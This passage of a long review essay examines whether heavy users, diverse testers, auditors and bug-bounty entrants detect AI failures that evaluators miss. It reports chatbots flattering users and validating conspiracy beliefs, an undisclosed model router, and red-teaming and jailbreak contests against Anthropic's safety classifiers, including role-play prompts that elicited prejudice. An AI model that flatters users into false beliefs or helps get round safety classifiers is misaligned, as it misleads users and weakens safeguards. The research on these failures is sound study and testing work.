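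These findings conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly flattering chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a condemning one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating influence shrank until people's choices no longer differed significantly from those made without it. The subject may also matter, since people's self-image is more at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a decision about shares.

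### Knowing about flattery and resisting it

Recognising flattery may not stop it from working. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a notice above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no notice and found it slightly less objective. But the warning did not reliably change how right they thought they had been, or how willing they were to make amends.

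In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08, which was not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, but the two effects are nearly the same size, so the warning may have done a little of both. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read advice that they were told came from either a person or an AI system. They trusted the advice less when they were told it came from AI, but flattery in it swayed them about as much.

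Warnings seem to work better against political persuasion than against flattery. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut the persuasion by about half. This is possibly because a political argument usually challenges what a person already thinks, so a suspicious reader knows which claims to resist, whereas resisting an answer that flatters their existing views would require them to doubt themselves.

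Theoretical work suggests that flattery could mislead even a perfect reasoner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a user who always draws the right conclusion from the evidence and knows the chatbot's strategy. In the model, the chatbot can still raise the chance that this user will spiral into a delusion. Real users may not want to resist. The paper cites studies in which some people who detected sycophancy stopped taking the chatbot seriously, while others accepted it, including one who described the chatbot as manipulating people, "just not in a bad way".

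### How people rate risky conversations

Most of these experiments involved only brief conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use by having Claude models classify about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could usually see the risk but not what happened afterwards.

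About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. In one group of conversations, users presented coincidences and technical glitches as signs of a conspiracy against them, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users usually built on such answers and seldom tested them. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that these users asked for verdicts and mostly accepted them, rather than being passively manipulated.

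The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. (A company that trains its models on such ratings may reinforce the behaviour, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.) The share of thumbs up fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But it stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief.

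Feedback probably explains much of this difference. Someone whose message ends a relationship may learn within hours that it was a mistake, while someone who now believes that their colleagues are spying on them may never see evidence they would accept. However, the low ratings for regretted actions are partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified such cases partly by expressions of regret. People who acted on bad advice and never came back to complain would be missing. People who rate their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

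For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they did not measure how much anyone used Claude. They did rate signs of reliance within a conversation, such as a person saying they could not get through the day without Claude, and conversations with stronger signs carried more risk. This does not show that long use weakens judgement, because a person in a crisis might both rely on Claude more and be easier to mislead. Risk also varied with the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Someone who programs with Claude all day might therefore rarely encounter the problem and have little experience of recognising it.

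### Loneliness, dependence and hours of use

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They measured how much participants used a chatbot, as well as their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use.

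Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial does not show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or a third factor, such as losing a job, may cause both loneliness and heavy use. Fang and colleagues caution that high usage alone cannot explain these outcomes.

Fang and colleagues did not measure whether participants could recognise flattery. Their trial is still relevant, because someone who depends on a chatbot for company has a reason not to examine its praise too closely. They also cite research on Replika, a companion app, in which emotionally dependent users often saw the chatbot as having needs that they had to look after. Such a user might take a chatbot's plea not to log off for a friend's sadness rather than pressure. Standpoint theorists would see a resemblance to false consciousness, though the user may also be getting comfort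 that they value.

### How users catch a flattering chatbot

Many users notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from the second half of 2025. Some of the flattery, such as lavish praise for a routine technical question, was obvious even to inexperienced users. People found ways to test for the subtler kind. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed deliberately flawed ideas, and ChatGPT approved them. Others pretended to be somebody else, asked the same question with a different slant, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini.

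These tests work because the user no longer has to rely on a flattered opinion of their own work. Someone who plants a flaw already knows the right answer. Evaluators use similar methods. Naveed and Fain, for instance, used a published test of whether a model judges the same work differently when the user claims to have written it. A newcomer could run these tests on their first day with a chatbot, so the skill supports at most the weak privilege claim.

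Comparing versions from memory is less reliable. One person in the Reddit collection recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that the model became too agreeable after May. They may have been right about the later versions, but the best-documented episode of flattery in GPT-4o came at the end of April. Noshin and colleagues did not measure how much the posters used ChatGPT. People who didn't notice any flattery would also have had little reason to post about it.

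Users of companion apps object to some of what their companions say, even when they are emotionally attached to them. Fan, Pei and Xiao (2024), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, analysed 77 social media posts about discriminatory remarks by AI companions and interviewed 20 experienced users. They identified seven strategies that people used to correct their companions, including gentle persuasion and anger. But bigoted remarks and sexual harassment are immediately offensive, whereas flattery is pleasant. Emotional pressure falls between the two because a user may find it unpleasant and still take it for affection. Since the interviewees were all experienced users, the study could not show that long use had helped anyone notice the remarks. Long use may have helped more with learning which corrections worked.

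### The silent switch of September 2025

In September 2025, subscribers who had chosen a particular ChatGPT model, often GPT-4o, complained that a different one was answering some of their messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". A user's own account, lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September and credits an investigation of technical data from the service.

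OpenAI confirmed the switching a day later. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that might change models mid-chat when the conversation became sensitive or emotional. The system chose a model for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. OpenAI had announced something similar for people in acute distress earlier that month, but according to The Decoder, Turley's description covered a much wider range of conversations.

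The users were right that something had changed, and they noticed it in the kind of personal conversation where the risk of flattery is greatest. It is harder to tell how much their familiarity with GPT-4o helped them notice. None of these accounts records how many hours they had spent with it, and the technical data provided firmer evidence than anyone's impression of the model's style. OpenAI also confirmed that the system existed, but not that it caused every odd answer.

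Noticing a change does not show which version is at fault. OpenAI designed the replacement to handle sensitive subjects with extra care, and some people may have disliked it partly because it agreed with them less. Rathje and colleagues found that people see a chatbot that disagrees with them as highly biased, so someone used to constant agreement could sincerely report ordinary frankness as a fault. Others had good reason to complain whatever they thought of the answers, because they were paying to choose a model and the service was overriding their choice without showing it. Comparing the two models side by side would have helped separate these complaints, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which made the comparison harder.

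### What a friend or an outside reader can see

None of these studies compared how well the same people recognise flattery during a conversation, later, and in someone else's chat. Hindsight seems to help when the advice leads to a result the person cannot explain away, as with the regretted messages. A change of model helps by giving people a contrast, although they may then blame the better version.

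Reading someone else's conversation probably helps more, because the reader's self-image is not at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. This hampers people in judging their own chats but may make them useful readers of other people's. For example, a woman who believes her own chatbot's praise may still immediately suspect that her brother's chatbot is flattering him.

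Cheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, although they had heard only the poster's account. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This shows that people who have been reassured by a chatbot can often get a different answer by asking other people. It does not show that strangers are better judges of quarrels in general, because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned.

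A friend or relative may also have information that neither the chatbot nor a stranger has. They may have met the partner the chatbot called a narcissist based on only the user's side of an argument, or remember that the user's last business plan sounded just as good. But friends flatter people too, and relatives may have their own reasons for disliking a decision.

The people who most need an outside view may be the least likely to get one. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter of users either lacked support from other people or had rejected it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes the further risk that an agreeable chatbot makes human company less appealing by comparison. A user might then stop seeing a friend who would have told them their plan was weak.

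Evaluators are also outside readers, and they can compare thousands of conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann found their chatbot's bias by having a language model count the arguments on each side in thousands of transcripts, and they checked its ratings against those of human assistants. One participant could not have measured that bias from a handful of chats. Evaluators can detect flattery that the user missed or enjoyed, which is close to the opposite of what the strong privilege claim predicts. An evaluator who deferred to users' ratings would often approve that flattery.

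Users still know some things that a transcript does not contain. Sharma and colleagues could measure only potential harm because they could rarely see what people valued or what they did after closing the chat. Only the person who sent a message can report that it "wasn't me", as some of Claude's users did. Developers could learn more of this by asking people about a conversation several weeks later, in addition to inviting a thumbs up at the time. They could learn as much from someone who consulted a chatbot once about a divorce as from someone who talks to one every night.

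## Do ordinary and more diverse testers find harms that experts miss?

Evaluators can notice flattery that the flattered user misses, but they have blind spots too, especially about people unlike themselves. Researchers have studied whether ordinary users can find what evaluators miss by testing the systems they use, and whether professional testing improves when the testers have more varied backgrounds. These studies compare people by identity or life experience, not by hours of AI use, so they offer only indirect evidence about heavy users.

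### How Twitter's users tested its photo cropping

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a black colleague. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures for previews, and this preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. He flipped the picture left to right and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one might explain the result, but McConnell still appeared when the ties were swapped. Twitter said it had tested the cropping program for bias before using it. After the complaints, it planned to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

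In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) used this case to introduce the idea of everyday auditing, in which people detect, investigate and make sense of a computer system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely.

Noticing Twitter's cropping problem didn't require long experience of the site, because one picture was enough to reveal it. The man who noticed it had just been posting about Zoom's failure to recognise his colleague's face, so he was already thinking about this kind of fault. Other users then contributed many more pictures and several rival explanations, which one person would have taken much longer to work through.

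Some of the "everyday" users in the 15 cases were specialists. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher, found that a face-analysis program could not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. She needed her training to show how widespread the problem was, which she did by measuring how accurately commercial programs classified people of different genders and skin tones.

Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news for more, so their collection can't show how often users are right. But it does suggest that publicity is a poor guide to whether a complaint is correct. Many small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. The accusation drew wide attention and led to lawsuits, but nobody proved it. Booking.com users discovered that a hotel still received 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark in every category.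 They were right, and the site later lowered its minimum score to 1, but hardly anybody heard about the problem.

### How people's own experience guides their search

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how 23 people of varied backgrounds looked for harm. Each spent about an hour looking for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. They then kept a two-week diary of possible harms they came across online, and were paid $5 a report for up to six reports. They submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. In just under half (77), the participant described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm.

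Participants usually found the biases the researchers expected, and some the researchers did not expect. For instance, many pointed out that the pictures for "wedding" included no disabled people. Participants often drew on their own lives. One who described herself as plus-size noticed that pictures of a "group of people" lacked larger bodies, and a computer science student guessed that a search for computer scientists would return mostly men.

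Experience could also make people less critical. One participant saw nothing wrong with the amount of makeup in the results for "beautiful woman", and explained that her mother thought women should wear it. Another thought the results for the same search represented every race, while others complained that they saw no variety of skin tone. Seven participants treated the search results as evidence about the world. One saw mostly women in the pictures for an occupation and decided that the field must be mostly female. Like a flattering chatbot, a biased system can therefore influence the beliefs that a user would need in order to notice the bias.

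During recruitment, DeVos and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with algorithms, but they did not compare the findings by hours of use. The study also had no expert group doing the same searches, so it shows that ordinary people can find harms, but not that they find more than experts would.

### Lay auditors and a toxicity filter

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a comparison with experts. The researchers chose Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is, because technical experts had already audited it. They gave 17 people without technical training a tool called IndieLabel and looked at whether the participants found the same problems as the experts.

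Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a person can audit Perspective API with IndieLabel. The auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to predict from those ratings how the auditor would rate a much larger collection of comments. The auditor picks a topic, sees where Perspective API's scores differ from the predictions, and selects examples for a report to the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

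The lay auditors found problems that the experts had reported, and others that had received little attention. Perspective API was too lenient with veiled hatred that perpetuates stigma, and too strict with slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Members of those groups and their friends are more likely to know about the reclaimed slurs.

However, IndieLabel measures the program against the opinion of whoever is using it, so an auditor with unusual views will find many "errors", and two auditors can find opposite ones. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it to insult somebody, while others wanted the word removed altogether. The developer cannot satisfy both groups with one setting. The lay auditors also had a new tool that the earlier experts lacked, which may explain part of their success.

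### Auditing generative AI

The later work mostly confirms that ordinary people can find harms in generative AI, but it also shows that they often need help to use what they know. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot in which 11 people tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Ten had never used an image generator, but they still found things to criticise after the researchers showed them examples from expert audits.

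People in the pilot had more to say about places they had lived and jobs they knew. But with one exception, they did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to. This fits both the achievement thesis and Fazelpour and Fleisher's warning that a developer can recruit people from a group and still miss what the group knows.

Deng and colleagues then built a system that lets people compare sets of images side by side, read one another's findings and write structured reports. Forty-five users tried it for three weeks. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry reviewed the results and found the reports useful enough to act on. In earlier interviews, industry staff had said that covering their teams' blind spots was a key reason to involve users, but that they struggled to do it. All seven interviewees were using crowdwork platforms, which pay strangers for small online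 tasks. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools designed with educators in Hawai‘i, notes that such platforms may not produce the best audits and that few tools suit a particular community.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that collects a community's real conversations with chatbots and records what each person was trying to do and whether they think they succeeded. This would catch failures that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the purpose of the request.

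Cha (2026) makes the argument most favourable to heavy users in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*. Many chatbots now adapt to a person's past conversations, so an evaluator who starts with an empty account is not testing what a long-standing user sees. A user's reaction may also change over time. In Cha's example, somebody at first likes getting food suggestions from their own culture but later feels that the system has reduced them to a stereotype, even though each answer may look harmless on its own.

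Cha does not test the argument with an experiment, and limits it to harms that people can recognise and feel bad about. Long use matters in this argument because the relevant history takes time to build up. But the argument supports the weak privilege claim more than the strong one, since a user could let an evaluator read or copy that history. Cha also warns against relying on even more personalisation to teach chatbots each person's idea of harm, because users from marginalised groups would then have to do more of the explaining and give up more privacy.

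### Breaking a model and judging the result

Red teaming involves at least two jobs: provoking a failure and deciding whether the answer counts as one. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), tested whether belonging to the group under attack helps with either job.

A group of 225 red teamers in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. Each received instructions to make the chatbot break a particular rule. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target, such as Asian women. Members of the target group carried out half of these attacks, and people outside the group carried out the rest.

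Group members were no better than outsiders at provoking the failure they were asked for, succeeding in 26% of attempts compared with 29%. When Weidinger and colleagues counted any broken rule, group members succeeded in 41% of attempts and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Perhaps outsiders know common stereotypes well enough to prompt for them. The instructions may also have removed group members' main advantage by telling everyone which group to ask about. In the WeAudit pilot, people's experience seemed to help them most in deciding where to look.

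Membership mattered more for judging. Raters from the target group decided that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. The paper's text puts the figure for outsiders at 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The tables are more plausible, because they also show outsiders flagging about 40% of conversations in each of the two categories. The gap is therefore probably six or seven percentage points, and it was statistically significant only for hate speech. Only 17% of conversations had raters from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations.

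The raters' written reasons are more informative than the size of the gap. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to contradict a user's offensive statement, and they gave it more credit for disclaimers. So each kind of rater noticed, or cared about, some problems more than the other did.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how experience helps with attacks. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many employers and families look down on. Participants made 82 attempts to get a chatbot of their choice to express this prejudice, and judged 52 of them successful. One participant had heard that parents in a particular area usually want tutors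 from famous universities, so they had the chatbot play a parent gossiping after interviewing a tutor.

An outsider might not have thought of that scene, but Kim and colleagues had no group of outsiders for comparison. In the most common kind of attack, participants also told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character. When a chatbot belittles a graduate on request, that is weaker evidence of bias than when it does so while reviewing a job application. A company that relies on affected people to find such failures exposes them to insults about themselves. In this study, participants' distress rose sharply, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

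### What a public contest looked for

In August 2023 the hacking conference DEF CON held a three-day public contest to find faults in eight models from leading AI companies. Weidinger and colleagues later compared the topics of almost 3,900 conversations from the contest with those from their own study, from an earlier exercise at Anthropic, and from about 3,200 real conversations that users of another system had flagged because it behaved badly.

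About 30% of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, compared with 0.4% of those from DEF CON and about 1% from STAR. Another 13% were about images and software, which hardly appeared in any of the red-teaming exercises. DEF CON's contestants focused on passwords, personal and financial data, mathematics, and questions about how the models were trained.

This is good evidence that people who set out to break a model spend their time on different things from people who are trying to use one. It doesn't show that the users found worse failures or that their complaints were right. It also doesn't show whether a more varied group of contestants found different faults, because the comparison doesn't break the contest down by who took part. The exercises also used different models and instructions. Opening a contest to the public brings in more people, but if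 they all have the same goal, they may still neglect the dull requests that make up most everyday use.

### When experts and the public rate the same material

Two studies by Google researchers gave experts and a varied public the same material to judge, and reached nearly opposite results.

For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. An in-house safety expert also rated every conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the ratings. In 30% of the conversations, the experts saw a harm but most of the public raters did not. The reverse happened in 4%, or about 14 conversations. This suggests that the public missed far more harms than the experts did.

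Part of the reason may be that the experts write the company's safety guidelines, which cover things like promoting brands and taking political sides. Many people would not consider these dangerous. Majority voting also hides many objections. About a third of all the individual ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation still counts as "safe" if 40 of the 104 raters object to it.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. At least 20 people rated each image. The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones by raters trained in safety policy. This time the trained raters were more lenient, especially towards images that the recruits considered biased.

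However, the choice of images partly explains that result. Rastogi and colleagues wanted cases that people disagreed about, so they gave priority to images that only two of five trained raters had called unsafe, and then to images that only one had. Most of the trained raters had therefore not called these images unsafe, so it is unsurprising that they appear to have missed a lot. They missed more bias than sexual or violent content, which is more telling because judging bias depends more on knowing the people in the picture.

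The differences between demographic groups were real but modest. If one black and one white rater judged an image, the chance that the black rater would give the higher score was 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. For women and men it was 55%. Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters. Panels of South Asian, Latino or black raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images, or about 6%, that a panel of everyone else would probably pass. A company that drew its panel from only one background might therefore repeatedly miss the same small share of harms.

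### More people, more varied people, or the right people?

When a large, varied group finds something that a few experts missed, the simplest of several possible explanations is the number of people. A large group can catch a harm that each member alone would probably miss.

Relevant experience can have the same effect with far fewer people. Suppose that members of one group notice a certain insult half the time and everyone else notices it 2% of the time. Ten outsiders then have an 18% chance of catching it, while two members have a 75% chance. A mixed panel of ten that happens to include two members has a 79% chance. Variety is useful mainly when a developer doesn't know in advance whose experience will matter. The example shows how Jeong's distinction between a better mix of judges and better judges matters in practice.

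Most of the studies cannot separate these explanations. Lam studied 17 auditors, Deng 45 and Kim 20, but none of them compared the auditors with an equally large group of outsiders doing the same task. The Twitter case involved both thousands of people and one man's concern for a colleague.

Every panel in the simulation by Rastogi and colleagues had five members, so the number of raters cannot explain the differences between panels. The simulation shows that raters' backgrounds change which images a panel flags. But the researchers did not record the backgrounds of the trained raters, so they could not tell whether those raters judged differently because of their training or their backgrounds. STAR is the most direct test of relevant experience because it gave insiders and outsiders the same kinds of instructions. It found that experience affected judging but detected no effect on attacking.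 DICES shows that adding people may not help if the developer then takes a majority vote.

Hours of use are also different from relevant experience. A wheelchair user trying an image generator for the first time may notice that it makes every disabled person look lonely, while someone who has made 10,000 pictures with it may never have asked for one of a disabled person. None of these studies compared heavy and light users within the same group, so they can't show whether long use adds anything to relevant experience.

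### Do the raters know more, or do they want something else?

A sceptic could accept all these results and deny that they have anything to do with knowledge. Two people may disagree about whether an image is offensive because they have different values, without either having missed a fact.

Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and personal rating habits predict their safety ratings better than their demographic group does. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes groups that differ over whether a model should refuse a risky request, gently redirect the person or give practical advice, which looks like a disagreement about good conduct. Training does not remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the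 Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts differed consistently in how leniently they rated a chatbot's answers about mental health, with average ratings ranging from 3.64 to 4.19 out of 5.

Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it. The gap between black and white raters shrank from 57% on the first question to 53% on the second, and the gap between women and men shrank from 55% to 52%. If the groups differed mainly in what they knew about other people's reactions, the gaps should have remained. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about the raters' own reactions, although each rater may have had different "other people" in mind.

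*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) objects to discarding such disagreement because it is often signal rather than noise. That is right, but a signal about values calls for a different response from a signal about facts. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed questions.

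One way to tell knowledge from values is to have raters explain their ratings and see whether anyone changes their mind. If a rater points out that a phrase is an old insult, a colleague who didn't know this will probably agree at once. The evaluator then has the rater's knowledge too, as the weak privilege claim would predict. But when a chatbot said that most Hispanic people identify as Roman Catholic, one STAR rater defended the remark because they believed it was true. Someone can object to that remark as a stereotype without disputing its accuracy, so more information about Catholics would not settle the disagreement.

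Differences in values still matter to an evaluator, because a model failure includes behaviour that users would reject if fully informed. If most disabled users of an image generator dislike how it portrays them, the developer needs to know, even if nobody has made a factual mistake. It can find out by asking them, including those who rarely use the product. Their answers can show how many people object and why, but the developer still has to decide what to do when members of the same group disagree, as Lam's auditors did over the slur.

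## What have bug bounties shown about who finds failures?

In most of the studies above, researchers chose the testers, but in a bug bounty people decide for themselves whether to take part. The company pays only those who can show it a fault. It publishes a list of the faults it will pay for and how much it will pay. An outsider who finds one writes a report explaining how to reproduce it. The company's engineers then check whether the fault is real, how serious it is and whether somebody else reported it first.

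Google paid bounties for security faults to 632 people from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Most reports Google receives do not lead to a confirmed bug.

A bounty that anyone can enter is a fair test of the weak privilege claim. If heavy users tend to have better evidence or skill, they should make up a larger share of winners than of entrants. But no result could support the strong claim, because the company pays finders only after its engineers have seen the fault themselves and so know about it too.

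To run this test properly, a company would have to ask all its entrants, including those who found nothing, how much they use the product day to day. None of the programmes described below has published such figures. The available evidence covers the finders' occupations and methods, and what the companies were willing to pay for.

### What higher pay changed at Google

The most detailed figures come from ordinary software security, not AI behaviour. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in one bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the rewards for its least important targets unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The number of bugs from reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for such a bug rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Two other Google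 bounties, whose rewards stayed the same, showed no significant change.

The higher rewards did not noticeably increase the number of newcomers each month. Returning participants found more of the valuable bugs, and a few very productive newcomers joined them. Wang and colleagues infer that there are two types of finder. Professionals hunt for bugs as a major source of income and go where the pay is best. "Incidental" finders look for bugs as a hobby or come across one while using Google's products for something else, and will report it if the payment covers their trouble. The researchers think most finders are incidental.

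Incidental finders are the closest group to heavy users in this research, so that conclusion seems to favour the weak claim. However, the researchers had no information about anyone's job or use of Google's products. They inferred the two types from how many bugs people found and how that number changed with the rewards. Someone who reported a single bug may have found it by chance at work, or may be a professional who then moved to another company's bounty.

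The study also shows that the bugs a bounty program finds depend on what it pays for each kind. After the change, a smaller share of the bugs came from medium-value targets. A program may therefore find few bugs of some kind because the company offered little for them.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Unpaid users found the best-known bias in Twitter's photo-cropping program before the company offered money for finding others. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts that pictures from Colin Madland, a PhD student, started the controversy in 2020. Twitter then confirmed racial and gender biases in its own study and largely stopped using the program. In the summer of 2021, it released the model and code and gave the public one week to find harms that its study had missed. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) opened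 the contest to anyone with an account on HackerOne, a website that manages bounties.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that about 30 people and teams entered, and that five of them shared $7,000. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) describes their findings. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the $3,500 first prize. He generated realistic faces that differed in particular features and compared how strongly the algorithm favoured each one. It favoured faces that looked young, slim, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine. Other winners found that the algorithm sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or wheelchairs, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic script and lighter-skinned emoji over darker-skinned ones.

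Madland had noticed a problem from just one picture, but Kulynych had to compare many systematically. That took machine-learning skill and access to the model, neither of which would have come from years of reading Twitter. The other winners were a company, a machine-learning engineer, a human rights researcher trained in electrical engineering, and someone who stayed anonymous. The published accounts contain no information on how much any of them used Twitter.

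Kucenko and colleagues found four more organisations that had run or offered bias bounties by late 2024. Most of the winners they could identify had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even where the rules did not require them. The US Department of Defense, for instance, offered $24,000 for finding biases in a chatbot and told people they needed no coding experience. The winner, a security professional, showed among other things that the chatbot tended to assume senior officers were men. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a beginners' contest in which people mainly had to write prompts that produced harmful answers.

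These results don't show that engineers are better at noticing bias. If nine-tenths of the entrants are engineers, nine-tenths of the winners will probably be engineers too, even if their training gives them no advantage. People outside the field may never hear of a contest announced on a security website, or may assume it isn't meant for them. In its report on such bounties, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) warned against shutting out people from other fields, including community advocates.

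### Contests to break Claude's safeguards

Anthropic's bounties have mostly concerned jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The company built classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These are separate programs that check what people ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail.

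Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. The research paper of the same name estimates 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Both figures are uncertain because Anthropic estimated the total from a survey. It paid $50 for each response and spent almost $3,000, so it received fewer than 60 responses.

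Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, partly for their red-teaming experience, so the participants were not typical users. They also spent their hours attacking the model rather than using it for work.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make an updated version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, apparently leaving out anyone who failed at the first question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

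The public contestants had an easier task than the selected experts, which may explain why they succeeded where the experts had failed. The version the experts faced was so strict that it also refused many harmless requests, and the public had fewer questions to get through. The public also had an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, the kind of immediate feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning. Prize money may have helped as well. All the successes came after Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, but they also came after several days of practice.

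Anthropic named the four winning entrants, one of them a team of two, but did not publish their occupations or how much they used Claude, so the contest cannot show whether heavy users did better than security professionals or hobbyists. Even with those details, it would be a poor test of everyday experience, because someone who uses Claude all day for accounting or programming has no reason to encounter these safeguards or learn to defeat them.

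Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 in another bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in a newer version of the classifiers, in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The company does not call that exercise a bounty or say who took part.

### OpenAI's separate bounties

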